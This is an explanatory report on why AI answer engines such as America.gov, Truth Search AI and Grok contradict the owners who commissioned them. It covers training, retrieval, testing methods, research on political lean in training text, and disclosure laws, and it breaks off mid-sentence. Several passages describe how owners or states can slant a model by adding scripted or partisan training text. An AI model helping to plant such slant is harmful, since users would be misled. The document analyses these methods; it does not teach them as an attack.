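# Why AI answer engines can contradict the owners who commissioned or retrained them

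## What an answer engine is and who controls each part of it

An answer engine is a chatbot or AI search tool that generates its own answers to questions, often after searching the web. Its owner is the person, company or state that commissions it and decides what it is for. The answers sometimes contradict the owner's public claims, as has happened to Donald Trump with the search tool on his social network, Truth Social, and to Elon Musk with Grok, the chatbot of his company xAI.

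The newest case is America.gov, a chatbot for the whole US federal government that Trump unveiled on 29 September 2026. Cameron's *Trump launches government chatbot that contradicts some of his claims* reports that its launch-day answers included that Americans pay Trump's import tariffs, that prosecuted voter fraud is tiny compared with the number of votes cast, and that consumer prices are not going down. Mobile Marketing Magazine's *BlenderBot3 on Zuckerberg* (2022) reports that when the BBC asked Meta's prototype chatbot BlenderBot 3 about Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, in August 2022, it replied, "His company exploits people for money". BlenderBot 3 searched the internet before replying, so it may have been repeating opinions it found there.

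America.gov is a useful example because several organisations are involved in it. The White House's National Design Studio built the site, the General Services Administration (GSA) runs it, and it uses Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok models, according to Stan (2026), in *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics*.

### One question through the system

Take the question "Who won the 2020 election?" Much of what shapes the reply happened long before anybody typed it.

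Pre-training is the first and largest stage. The developer (the organisation that trains the underlying model, which may not be the owner) trains the model to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection. Each wrong prediction slightly changes the weights, a very large set of numbers inside the model. Most text about the 2020 election has Joe Biden winning it, so his name becomes a likely continuation of a sentence about the winner. The developer can influence this by choosing what goes into the collection and how often each part is used. Snoswell's *How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi?* gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. OpenAI thought Wikipedia was of higher quality than its other datasets and used it up to six times more in training.

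The result is a base model, which continues text and doesn't necessarily answer questions. Given a quiz question, it may well produce another one instead of an answer.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples or ratings, turns the base model into one that answers questions. Snoswell explains that developers write manuals of preferred conduct, and that human reviewers or other AI systems grade the model's replies against them. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make well-graded replies more likely. This stage gives a model its tone and much of its caution about politics.

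Everything else happens when a user asks a question. The software first puts the system prompt before the user's words. This prompt contains written instructions from the owner or developer about what the model is for and how it should behave. In the next step, called retrieval, the software searches for relevant documents and adds passages from them to the same input. For America.gov, the documents come from about 29,000 government websites.

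People often confuse retrieval with training, including people who build answer engines. At the launch of America.gov, Joe Gebbia, the US chief design officer, said it was "trained specifically on one official source of truth", meaning the government. But according to FedScoop's *Trump launches AI-fueled America.gov in bid to tie government services together*, he also promised that the platform would have immediate access to updates to government websites. Retrieval works that way, but training doesn't. America.gov uses Gemini and Grok, which Google and xAI had already trained, and gives them government pages through retrieval.

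The model then writes its reply one piece at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece, and the software usually picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. Some systems add a filter, a separate check on the question or the draft reply that can substitute a stock response. On the morning of 30 September, Lotz asked America.gov who won the 2020 election and got a refusal ending "I do not provide political commentary, including election results" (Lotz 2026, *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*). A filter, a line in the system prompt, or caution left over from fine-tuning could have produced that sentence, and an outsider can't tell which from the wording alone.

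The same question can therefore get different answers at different times without anyone intending it. David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the Office of Personnel Management, gave Lotz some possible benign explanations. The question may be close to the limit of what the model treats as too political, so chance determines how it responds to each user. Gemini and Grok may handle the question differently. The site may also return an old reply, since it stores some answers for up to two hours. Or somebody may have edited the system prompt between visits.

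### What each kind of owner can change

Owners differ a great deal in how many of these parts they can reach.

| Part | Trains its own model (xAI) | Tunes a model with public weights | Rents a model (Trump Media) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training text | Chooses it | Inherits it | Inherits it |
| Fine-tuning | Full control | Can add more | Usually none, or only what the developer sells |
| System prompt | Writes it | Writes it | Writes its own instructions |
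| Retrieval | Builds it | Builds it | Adjusts it through the developer's settings |
| Filter | Builds it | Builds it | Can add one, but may not be able to remove the developer's |

xAI is owner and developer at once, so what holds it back is mostly cost and skill. Rumman Chowdhury, an AI researcher whom Musk dismissed from Twitter in 2022, called changing the training data to suit one's goals "fairly expensive" in Axios' *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale*. The same article gives two other routes. Human raters can reward the answers the owner likes, or the developer can build a smaller model out of a larger one, a process called distillation, and give the smaller model a slant on the way.

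An owner in the middle column downloads weights that a developer has published and runs them on its own machines. Meta AI (2022) released BlenderBot 3 this way, with the code and datasets included, though many later releases leave out the training data. The owner can fine-tune the model as much as it likes and needs nobody's permission for a particular answer, but the developer's training has already shaped what the model says about subjects such as the 2020 election.

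Renting works through an application programming interface (API), which lets the owner's software send a question to the developer's computers and get an answer back. Trump Media, the company behind Truth Social, built Truth Search AI this way, using the API of the AI search company Perplexity. That API includes source selection, a setting that limits retrieval to websites the owner has chosen. In *New chatbot on Trump’s Truth Social platform keeps contradicting him* (Harwell, 2025), a Perplexity spokesman first said that Truth Social had used the setting. He later said only that it probably had, because Perplexity doesn't see or control what its API customers do. Since the developer can't see which websites the renter picked and the renter can't inspect how the developer trained the model, possibly nobody has all the information needed to explain an odd answer.

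America.gov doesn't fit neatly into the table because the government rents the models but also publishes the websites they draw on, and it can rewrite those websites whenever it wants. Few private owners can rewrite any sources except their own pages. In *America.gov*, Moynihan expects the government's control over these sources to make the answers less reliable. He found the site basically sound when he tried it, but the political scientist Dan Drezner got no useful reply when he asked whether vaccines cause autism. Moynihan attributes this to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention no longer providing reliable scientific information on the subject.

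### Contradiction, overshoot, inconsistency

An answer engine can miss its owner's views in more than one way.

A contradiction is an answer that denies something the owner has publicly asserted, whether or not the assertion is true. For example, the White House told Cameron that foreigners will ultimately bear the cost of tariffs, but its chatbot answered that Americans pay them.

Overshoot is movement in the owner's direction that goes further, or covers more subjects, than the owner wanted. The notorious case is Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" in July 2025 after Musk had pushed for a more "politically incorrect" chatbot. Overshoot in breadth is harder to establish. The New Republic's *Trump Reprograms Government AI Chatbot to Stop Fact-Checking His Lies* reports that on 30 September America.gov gave its line about political commentary in reply to a question about how many people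 would lose access to Medicaid and other services. Such a question is close to the core of what a guide to federal services is for. The reply is overshoot if the aim was only to keep the site out of arguments about elections, but the GSA hasn't said what the aim was, or whether there was one.

An answer engine is inconsistent when it handles the same question in incompatible ways on different occasions. While Lotz was getting refusals on the morning of 30 September, a colleague in northwest Arkansas was told that Biden had won by 306 electoral votes to 232. By the time Lotz's article appeared that day, she was getting direct answers again.

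### Testing for a match

All this makes a screenshot weak evidence. It records one answer from one version of the system, and people mostly post surprising answers. If an answer engine denies one of its owner's claims one time in ten, and twenty people each ask about it once, the chance that at least one of them sees a denial is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Any one of them has a 90% chance of not seeing a denial.

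The remedy is to measure a model's stance, meaning the side it takes on an issue across many wordings and repeated answers. The first step is to ask the same question in fresh conversations and count the results. The number of answers has to be fairly large, because even twenty without a single denial are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true denial rate of about 14%. Each answer also has to be newly generated. If a site stores answers for two hours, twenty requests in ten minutes may all return the same stored answer.

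The wording of a question may also affect the answer. In a private browser window in Jacksonville, one of Lotz's colleagues asked who won the 2020 election and then what federal sources say about who won, and got different responses. The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* reports that on 30 September the news agency AFP asked America.gov about the claim that the United States had its "worst inflation" ever under Biden. America.gov answered no and gave official price data. The New Republic reports that the CNN reporter Daniel Dale asked much the same question that day and got a refusal. The wording differed slightly, the hour and the machine probably differed too, and the model may have. To find out which of these mattered, a tester would have to vary one at a time and hold the others constant.

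A forced choice (yes or no, agree or disagree) is easy to count, but it leaves out qualifications. Bobby Kogan, a budget analyst at the Center for American Progress, asked America.gov for a one-word answer on whether Trump's 2025 budget law had on average made the poorest Americans poorer and the richest richer. It answered "Yes." An open question might have produced caveats, or an estimate with a source. But somebody has to score open answers, and reasonable scorers could disagree. For example, Truth Search AI said Barack Obama ranked highest in polls of living presidents, then added that conservative commentators often name Trump as the best. Scorers could differ on whether that was a contradiction. It seems best to use both forms and to count refusals separately, since a refusal neither denies nor supports the owner's claim.

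A test of what the owner changed also needs a baseline. Axios' *Truth Social's Perplexity search comes with Trump-friendly media sources* (2025) had the right design because reporters put the same seven questions to Truth Search AI and to Perplexity's public site at roughly the same time. The two shared no sources, yet most of the answers were similar. Seven questions is a small sample, but the comparison at least separates the effect of Trump Media's settings from that of Perplexity's model.

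By these standards, The New Republic's headline that Trump reprogrammed the chatbot goes beyond the evidence. A deliberate edit is plausible, because several people got nearly identical refusals within a day of the launch, and Stan cites the Associated Press as reporting that the refusals began while Trump was still speaking. But a borderline question and a stock phrase could produce much the same pattern, and the later return of the original answers is consistent with either a reversed edit or no edit.

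### What owners ask for

Whether an answer counts as a miss depends on what the owner wanted, and owners tend to want several things at once.

Musk presents Grok as truth-seeking and free from bias. According to Snoswell, who relies on a Business Insider investigation, xAI told the staff who rate Grok's answers to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". Grok was also supposed to avoid imposing opinions that confirm or deny a user's bias, and to avoid crediting both sides of a debate when they don't both have merit. Each instruction is defensible, but together they leave raters to decide which debates have only one good side. In June 2025, unhappy with Grok's answers on divisive questions, Musk also pledged to retrain it. He would probably see no conflict between this and truth-seeking. If the training text is full of errors, as he says, a more truthful Grok would also agree with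 him more often. This reasoning is coherent and fails only where the evidence contradicts his views.

The US government has put two of the demands into an executive order that Trump signed on 23 July 2025. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025) allows agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and admit uncertainty where information is incomplete. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires them to be nonpartisan tools that don't manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless a user's prompt calls for them or the user can readily see them.

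The neutrality clause is even-handed if read narrowly, but its only example is DEI. The order's opening section calls DEI an "existential threat to reliable AI" and counts concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as part of it. Trump was blunter at the signing. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes him attacking "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models. The order doesn't require a model to agree with the president. On the 2020 election, following the order means contradicting him, because a model that puts historical accuracy first will answer that Biden won.

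The order also lets companies that sell models to the government meet the neutrality principle by being open about ideological judgments, for instance by disclosing the system prompt. This provision doesn't clearly cover instructions that an agency writes for itself. When Axios asked America.gov for its instructions, the reply was "I cannot share or reconstruct internal instructions."

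## What broad internet text teaches a model before anyone tunes it

An owner's instructions go to a model that has already been pre-trained. During pre-training, the software scores the model only on how well it predicts text, and nobody tells it what to answer about tariffs or elections. The model picks up the text's leanings along with its grammar.

### Predicting the next word

For each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text, the software charges the model a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model had given to that token. Over a whole text the penalties add up to

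L = −Σ log p(next token | all the tokens before it)

The loss for a token is 0 if the model gave it a probability of 100%, 0.69 at 50% and 4.6 at 1%. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the total loss, which is calculated the same way whether or not the text is true.

Suppose the same opening words are followed by claim A in n_A passages and by claim B in n_B passages. If the model assigns probability p to A and 1 − p to B, the total penalty is −n_A log p − n_B log(1 − p). The penalty is lowest where its slope is zero, which happens when n_A/p = n_B/(1 − p). Solving for p gives n_A/(n_A + n_B), which is A's share of the passages.

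If a training set had 1,000,000 passages asserting A and 50,000 asserting B, the owner's claim, a model would minimize its average penalty by giving A a probability of 1,000,000/1,050,000, or 95.2%, and B the other 4.8%. The average penalty would then be 0.19 per passage, compared with 0.69 if the model split its probability evenly and 0.23 if it gave A 99%. Training therefore pushes the model towards the frequencies in the text, whether it starts with too little probability on A or too much.

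To make B as likely as A, the owner has to add 950,000 passages with B, nineteen times as many as already exist. To give B a 90% probability, it would have to add 8,950,000. Deleting 950,000 of the passages with A would also make the two equally likely, if the owner could find them. Repeating the existing passages with B is easier but may not be enough. If the developer showed the model each one six times, they would count as 300,000 passages and raise B's probability to only about 23%.

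The answers users see also depend on how the software picks from the probabilities. With the usual weighted random choice, the owner's original 50,000 passages produce B in about one answer in 21. If the software always takes the most likely continuation, users get only A until the owner's passages outnumber those for A, and then only B. An owner who had added 900,000 passages would still see only A, and might well conclude that the passages had no effect.

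### A claim and a report of a claim

Real models generalise across similar passages rather than keeping a separate tally for every sentence. Among other things, they learn who says what.

The probability in the formula depends on all the preceding words, including any name. Suppose 40,000 of the 50,000 passages with B attribute it to the owner and the other 10,000 state it as fact, while all 1,000,000 passages with A state it as fact. After the words "according to" and the owner's name, B is almost certain. In an unattributed sentence, its probability is about 1%, because only 10,000 of the 1,010,000 unattributed passages contain B. A model trained on this text can correctly attribute B to the owner and still state A as fact when a user leaves out the name.

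This makes the owner's job harder than the first calculation suggests. Speeches, interviews and press releases mostly strengthen the link between the owner's name and the claim. Parity would take another 990,000 passages that state the claim as fact. Trump's claim to have won the 2020 election is probably an example. A great many articles mention it, but they usually attribute it to him and often give the official result nearby. Counting every passage that mentions the claim would greatly overestimate how much the text supports it.

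The type of document may also matter. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) cites earlier findings that models trained on conflicting facts tend to follow the more formal version, and that their truthfulness depends partly on the kind of author a text implies. If so, an owner could influence a model's answers more with an encyclopaedia entry than with a social media post of the same length.

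### Whether truth gets any help

Even when a true claim and a false one appear equally often, a model might assign a higher probability to the true one, for instance because it fits better with the rest of the text. Krestnikov tested a simple version of this idea by training models from scratch on worked mathematics problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only copied frequencies would split the probability 50/50 between the two solutions.

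The result depended on whether the errors were consistent. When they were random, a model with 86 million parameters (individual weights) gave the correct solution 59.0% of the probability, counting every error the generator could have produced. When all the errors followed one false rule, the correct solution got 48.8%, so it had no advantage. That share was slightly below half because the false solutions were shorter. The model favoured the false solution more often as the false rule became more common, in 72% of comparisons when the rule was in 60% of the text and in 90% when it was in 80%. The model also showed no sign of favouring the true version when names in Wikipedia paragraphs were replaced consistently, so that every "France" became "Japan".

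Krestnikov concludes that the training objective has no built-in "truth compass" in these settings. The paper is a single-author preprint, and its models have at most about 3 billion parameters, far fewer than commercial ones. The current version withdraws three claims made in the first. In one further test, a consistent false rule did somewhat worse, for reasons that remain unclear.

The finding is partly encouraging for owners, since a claim doesn't seem to become less probable to a model merely because it is false, provided everyone repeats it the same way. But Krestnikov's false rule didn't have to compete with other evidence. A false claim about tariffs appears in the training text alongside customs rules, company accounts and price statistics, which a model also has to predict. Krestnikov leaves open what happens in subjects where bodies of real-world knowledge compete.

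Frequency also affects how easily someone can override an answer later. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) examines what happens when a prompt contradicts a fact the model memorised, for example by putting London where a fact about Poland should have a Polish city. The more often the subject appears in the training text, the more likely the model is to give the memorised answer anyway. This pattern appears across 31 models, though model families differ a good deal. US presidents and elections are among the most frequent subjects, so an owner is likely to find it hard to correct answers about them with a prompt.

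### How the training text leans

Outsiders can't measure the political content of most commercial models' training text, because the developers don't publish it. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) therefore used three models with public training text: OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They chose models whose training collections don't overlap, so a common source can't explain any political lean the models share. The current version of the paper analyses about 145,000 to 474,000 English documents from each of six datasets, excluding code and mathematics.

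Two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4-31B, labelled each document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. If only one labelled a document neutral, the other's label counted. If one labelled it left-leaning and the other right-leaning, Gemma's label counted.

| Dataset | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-to-right ratio | Correlation with the model's stances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
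| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, main pre-training | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, end of pre-training | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pre-training | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 | 0.88 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pre-training | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 | 0.66 (not significant) |
| SFT mix | OLMo 3, fine-tuning on example answers | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 | 0.96 |
| DPO mix | OLMo 3, fine-tuning on preferred answers | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 | 0.93 |

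Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in all six datasets, by ratios from about 1.7:1 to 6.3:1. Most documents have no political lean. About 5.4% of documents in the pre-training datasets have one, compared with about 2.5% in the fine-tuning datasets.

The labels are quite imperfect: when Ceron and colleagues checked them against 2,923 news articles that people had rated, the two models together caught 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones. Missing more left-leaning than right-leaning documents would make the true left-to-right ratios higher than the reported ones. The models did better on 145 political documents taken from training text, catching 81% of the left-leaning ones and 89% of the right-leaning ones. More worrying, they gave a political label to 14% of the neutral news articles. Ordinary web pages are presumably easier to recognise as neutral,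 but there are so many of them that even a small rate of such errors could account for a fair part of the 5.4%.

As a further check, Ceron and colleagues looked at which news outlets the documents came from. In the three datasets with web addresses, left-leaning outlets supplied 80% to 86% of the documents that matched a list of 94 outlets. This estimate still depends partly on the classifier, although they describe it as independent, because they only looked at documents the classifier had already labelled left or right. The list itself is also mostly left-leaning, with 74 of the 94 outlets (79%) classed that way. The check therefore supports the direction of the skew but provides little evidence about its size.

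A left-leaning document can be about anything, so Ceron and colleagues also measured stance on eight policy issues. They used another language model, GPT-5.4 mini, to label documents as supporting or opposing each policy, then calculated a score as (support − oppose)/(support + oppose). In RefinedWeb, for example, 839 documents support more environmental protection and 217 oppose it, which gives a score of 0.59. For restricting migration, 234 support it and 280 oppose it, which gives −0.09. How far the text leans therefore depends heavily on the subject, and this dataset is nearly balanced on migration.

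The study measured the models' own stances with 239 statements from European voting-advice websites. Each statement was given to the model 30 times in each of 72 combinations of wording and instructions, which produced 2,160 answers per statement. Across the eight issues, the correlation between the models' stances and those in the training text averaged 0.88 over seven pairs of model and dataset. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rise and fall together perfectly.

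Fine-tuning can't fully explain these leanings, because the OLMo 3 base model already leans the same way as its tuned versions, and its stances correlate with those in its pre-training text at 0.91 to 0.92. Falcon 2 leans much the same way. Pythia, however, slightly favors restrictions on migration, and its correlation isn't statistically significant, partly because it gave so many unusable answers. Base models generally answer such questions erratically, so their stances are weaker and harder to measure.

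The correlation of 0.88 is weaker evidence than it sounds. Each coefficient is based on only eight issues, and for Falcon 2 the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.46 to 0.98. The stances in the four pre-training datasets are also very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96, so OLMo 3 would probably match Falcon 2's training text almost as well as its own. The coefficient also ignores how far left or right the stances are overall, so a model could be well to the left of its training text on every issue and still score close to 1. Ceron and colleagues call the relationship "associative rather than causal" and warn that it doesn't show that changing the text would change the model proportionally.

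An older study found the opposite pattern in base models. Santurkar and colleagues (2023), as cited in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025), found that base models leaned conservative on US opinion questions and moved left after tuning on human ratings. The models and the questions were different, and either could explain the disagreement. Gurgurov and colleagues tested seven tuned models in 14 languages and found that larger models usually gave more left-libertarian answers, though this pattern often didn't hold in Turkish, Slovenian, Polish and Persian. They didn't test base models, so their result can't separate the effect of pre-training from that of tuning.

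### Changing the text on purpose

Showing causation requires changing the text and seeing what happens to the model. Feng, Park and colleagues made an early attempt in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023). They continued pre-training two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six collections of similar size, made up of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from news sites and from Reddit. Before and after this training, they gave the models the political compass, a 62-statement test that scores economic and social views on separate scales from −10 to 10.

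Further training generally moved the models toward the political leaning of the added text. The largest shift Feng and colleagues report came from left-leaning Reddit posts, which moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 (conservative) to −3.03 (liberal). Most shifts were much smaller. On average, Reddit text moved RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and news text by 0.64. Feng and colleagues suspected that the added collections were too small or the training too short to outweigh the original text, so they tried more data and more passes through it. The model's social score changed somewhat but didn't approach either end of the scale, and its economic score stayed near the centre.

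In one of the six studies in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues continued the pre-training of Llama 2 13b, a Meta model with public weights, on Chinese news articles that the government had scripted. After only 6,400 articles, the model's answers to Chinese-language questions about China's leaders and institutions were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time.

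Waight and colleagues ran two comparisons to find out whether the scripting mattered or just the Chinese text. They trained one model on state-controlled but unscripted news from the same dates and topics, and another on a random sample of Chinese web pages. Both became more favourable, but less so than the model trained on scripted news. Asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one with extra web pages answered yes, while the model with scripted news answered that China is a democratic country.

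These 6,400 articles are far fewer than the 950,000 passages in the invented example, but the two numbers measure different things. Llama 2 had been trained on relatively little Chinese text, so the new articles had little to compete with, and they were added at the end of its pre-training. An American owner adding English text about American politics would be competing with far more existing text. An answer also counted as more favourable if its tone improved only slightly, whereas an owner who wants to end a contradiction has to reverse the answer. Waight and colleagues say they can't know how closely their procedure resembles the training of commercial models.

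A government can supply enough text to influence what a model learns. In CulturaX, a public training collection, 3.1 million Chinese documents (1.64% of the Chinese portion) share long strings of words with state-coordinated media. That is about 41 times as many documents as Chinese Wikipedia contributes. Among documents that mention particular political leaders or institutions, the share reaches 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents come from known government or news sites, so most of the wording must have spread through other sites.

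The behaviour of commercial models is consistent with this account. Nine annotators compared GPT-3.5's answers to questions asked in Chinese and English. When the questions were about China, they judged the answer to the Chinese version more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time, compared with about 50% for other subjects. Those tests used models from 2023 and 2024, but in a follow-up, co-author Messing found that current models complete memorised phrases from state media at substantially higher rates. *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025) reports that all 11 models tested, Chinese and foreign, gave more pro-China answers in Mandarin than in English.

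Language is an imperfect proxy for training text, though. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* points out that a model's region of origin affects its training text, the languages it supports and the moderation rules its developer applies, and that outsiders can hardly separate these. The altered-text experiment is the most useful evidence here because the answers change even though only the text is altered.

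### Slanted text or accurate answers

Internet text influences a model's leanings, and the collections that researchers have measured lean left. People disagree about whether this explains why answer engines contradict owners such as Musk and Trump.

Soon after Grok's release in December 2023, Musk blamed its slant on the training text, complaining that the internet is "overrun with woke nonsense", as quoted in the newsletter Musk Watch. He later planned to have Grok rewrite its own training text for the same reason. A year after the release, Igor Babuschkin, then an engineer at xAI, said the main cause was biased ChatGPT answers in xAI's training data. If he was right, Grok had partly learned its slant from a competitor's product, and removing progressive websites from the data wouldn't have solved the problem.

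The opposing view is that the answers are correct. America.gov's 2020 electoral count and its price data for Biden's presidency come from public records, which even a perfectly balanced training set would contain.

Each side has a good case, but for a different kind of question. The number of electoral votes Biden won is a fact, so a lean in the training text matters there only if it makes the model wrong. Whether a country should admit fewer migrants is a question of values, and no record can prove an answer correct. A model that favours one side in most of 2,160 answers to it has a lean, however accurate it is elsewhere. Other contested questions, such as who will ultimately bear the cost of a tariff, have relevant evidence, but the answer depends on definitions, time spans and economic models.

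Ceron and colleagues mostly measured the values that documents express. They count how many documents favour more welfare spending or fewer migrants, and their classifier doesn't check whether a document is accurate. Some of its cues also come close to treating ordinary language as partisan. The instructions list "death tax" as an example of right-leaning vocabulary and "estate tax" as left-leaning, although "estate tax" is the tax's legal name, so a dry article about tax law could pick up a left-leaning cue. Ceron and colleagues don't argue that training text should be balanced, and they leave the relation between political stance and factual accuracy to future work.

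Feng and colleagues trained copies of RoBERTa on partisan text, then trained each copy to detect false statements in a dataset from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The original RoBERTa scored 88.8% on this task. The copies trained on left-leaning text scored 88.6% (news) and 87.8% (Reddit), and those trained on right-leaning text scored 86.5% (news) and 86.0% (Reddit). Copies trained on left-leaning text were also worse at catching misinformation from left-leaning outlets such as CNN and the New York Times, while copies trained on right-leaning text were worse at catching it from right-leaning outlets.

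Right-leaning text reduced accuracy more than left-leaning text did, which counts against the view that shifting a model to the right would bring it closer to the truth. But left-leaning text created blind spots too, so disagreeing with Musk doesn't by itself show that a model is accurate. The test treats PolitiFact's verdicts as the truth, which people who distrust fact-checkers won't accept. It also measures how a small 2019 model classifies statements, a fairly different task from answering questions.

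Defenders of the answers also cannot argue that a claim is probably true because the text repeats it often. The training objective rewards a widespread error as much as a widespread truth. Krestnikov cites TruthfulQA, a benchmark of popular misconceptions, as evidence that models reproduce falsehoods many people believe.

A fair test would need factual questions with documented answers, some awkward for the left and some for the right. If slanted text were causing the contradictions, the model should make more errors that favour the left than the right. If accuracy were the cause, it should give the documented answer whichever side that embarrasses. The screenshots from America.gov can't settle this, because reporters chose claims by Trump that they had reason to think were false. They show that the chatbot can deny a false claim from the right, but they include no false claims from the left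 for comparison.

Still, slanted text seems to explain a model's policy leanings well, but it seems a poor explanation for why the model contradicts its owners about election results or official prices.

### Political violence, June 2025

In June 2025, an X user asked Grok whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. According to Musk Watch, Grok answered that data suggested "right-wing political violence has been more frequent and deadly", and mentioned the January 6 Capitol riot and the 2019 mass shooting in El Paso. Musk replied, "Major fail, as this is objectively false. Grok is parroting legacy media."

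Grok's sentence contains two claims, one about the number of incidents and one about deaths. Deaths are easier to count, but a few mass shootings can dominate the total, so the result depends on which attackers a researcher classes as right-wing. The number of incidents depends on what qualifies, so a count that includes arson, vandalism and assaults at protests could rank the two sides differently from one limited to killings or planned attacks. The starting year matters too. Grok referred to "data" without naming a dataset or a definition. It also described both of its examples as causing "significant fatalities", though far fewer people were killed in the riot than in El Paso.

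So Grok answered a contested question more confidently than its sentence could support. The answer may still be right. Musk Watch calls it accurate but doesn't cite a dataset either.

Musk also makes two claims in his reply. To support "objectively false", he would need a count that shows more incidents or deaths from left-wing violence than from right-wing violence, and he doesn't give one. His other claim, "parroting legacy media", is about where the answer came from, and it may well be true. News organisations presumably write many of the passages that compare violence on the left and the right, and a model trained to predict text will tend to reproduce the comparison they make most often. But the answer could still be correct, because news reports may repeat a sound count. To argue from the source that the answer is false, Musk would have to show that the reports give wrong numbers or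 leave out attacks by the left that a consistent definition would include.

It also isn't certain that pre-training produced the answer. In the same month, Musk attacked Grok for using information from Media Matters, a progressive watchdog group he was suing, and told it, "Your sourcing is terrible." The sources behind the answer he was criticizing could have reached Grok through retrieval or training. If Grok had looked up the figures on political violence when the user asked, rewriting the training text would not have changed the web pages it found.

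## Why training data is hard to inspect and trace

xAI was the only organisation in a position to investigate where Grok's answer on political violence came from, since it holds the training text and runs the software that searches the web for Grok. Most developers don't publish their training text. An owner who rents a model generally sees no more of it than the public does. Even the developer can't see very much, because the text runs to trillions of words and a finished model contains no record of which of them led to a given sentence.

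### What developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) roughly measures how secretive AI companies are by scoring 13 of them on 100 disclosure questions. Twenty of the questions cover training data, including the five largest sources of each type, the mix of languages, and whether any outsider has direct access. The average total score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, and training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney shared last place with 14.

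Part of the fall comes from a harder test, with 55 new questions and stricter versions of others. Scores also depend on how much a company cooperates. Wan and colleagues collected xAI's public information themselves, and companies that prepare their own reports score considerably higher.

Owners who download a model and run it themselves don't necessarily know more about its training data. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential companies that publish their models' weights, averaged 30. The weights are the result of training and don't include a list of the documents used.

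Two laws now require some disclosure. Article 53(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content on a standard template. For text, xAI's *Public summary of training content for Grok 4.5* (2026) ticks "More than 10 trillions tokens" and describes "a diverse corpus of publicly available information". The template offers only three size ranges for text, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* finds that the ranges often group very different models together, but that the questions about sources reveal meaningful differences between developers.

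The company's later *Public summary of training content for Grok 4.5 update for Grok 4.6* adds that the training data includes third-party content, data from users and contractors, and "internally generated data". That phrase could cover text that Grok wrote or rewrote, or something more routine. An owner trying to explain a contradiction about tariffs would need to know what claims about tariffs the training documents contain, and the summary's description is too broad to show that.

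California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers to publish a "high-level" summary of their training data. The summary must cover 12 topics, including the datasets' sources or owners, their approximate size, when the data was collected, and any use of synthetic data. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), the law treats anyone who substantially modifies a public AI system as a developer, and fine-tuning can count as a substantial change. An owner who fine-tunes a downloaded model might therefore have to summarize data that the original developer never showed them.

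xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, sued to block the law in December 2025. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its argument that training datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public". The company also argues that the law is too vague and unconstitutionally compels it to speak. California replies that the summaries are factual product information, which can help people work out where a system's biases come from.

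In early March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He found only that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win, not that the law was constitutional. According to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*, he accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets but found xAI's claims too general. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries without suing.

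The Ninth Circuit appeals court heard xAI's case on 18 November. Atkins (2026) writes in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* that the judges seemed sceptical of xAI, though Popular AI reports that one of them also asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had published no decision by 28 November, so the duty to disclose remained in force. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad free-speech ruling for xAI could also threaten other states' AI disclosure laws.

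Both sides seem to overstate the stakes for Grok itself. xAI has published a California summary of its training data that lists broad groups such as public internet data and third-party material. A competitor probably couldn't copy Grok from that summary, and a user probably couldn't use it to trace a political lean.

### Finding the same words

Suppose an owner does have all the text. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool for the OLMo models, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes their training data. The collection behind one of these models has 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. If a token is about three-quarters of a word, a person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need some 26,000 years to get through it. OLMoTrace searches it in about 4.5 seconds per answer. It works as follows:

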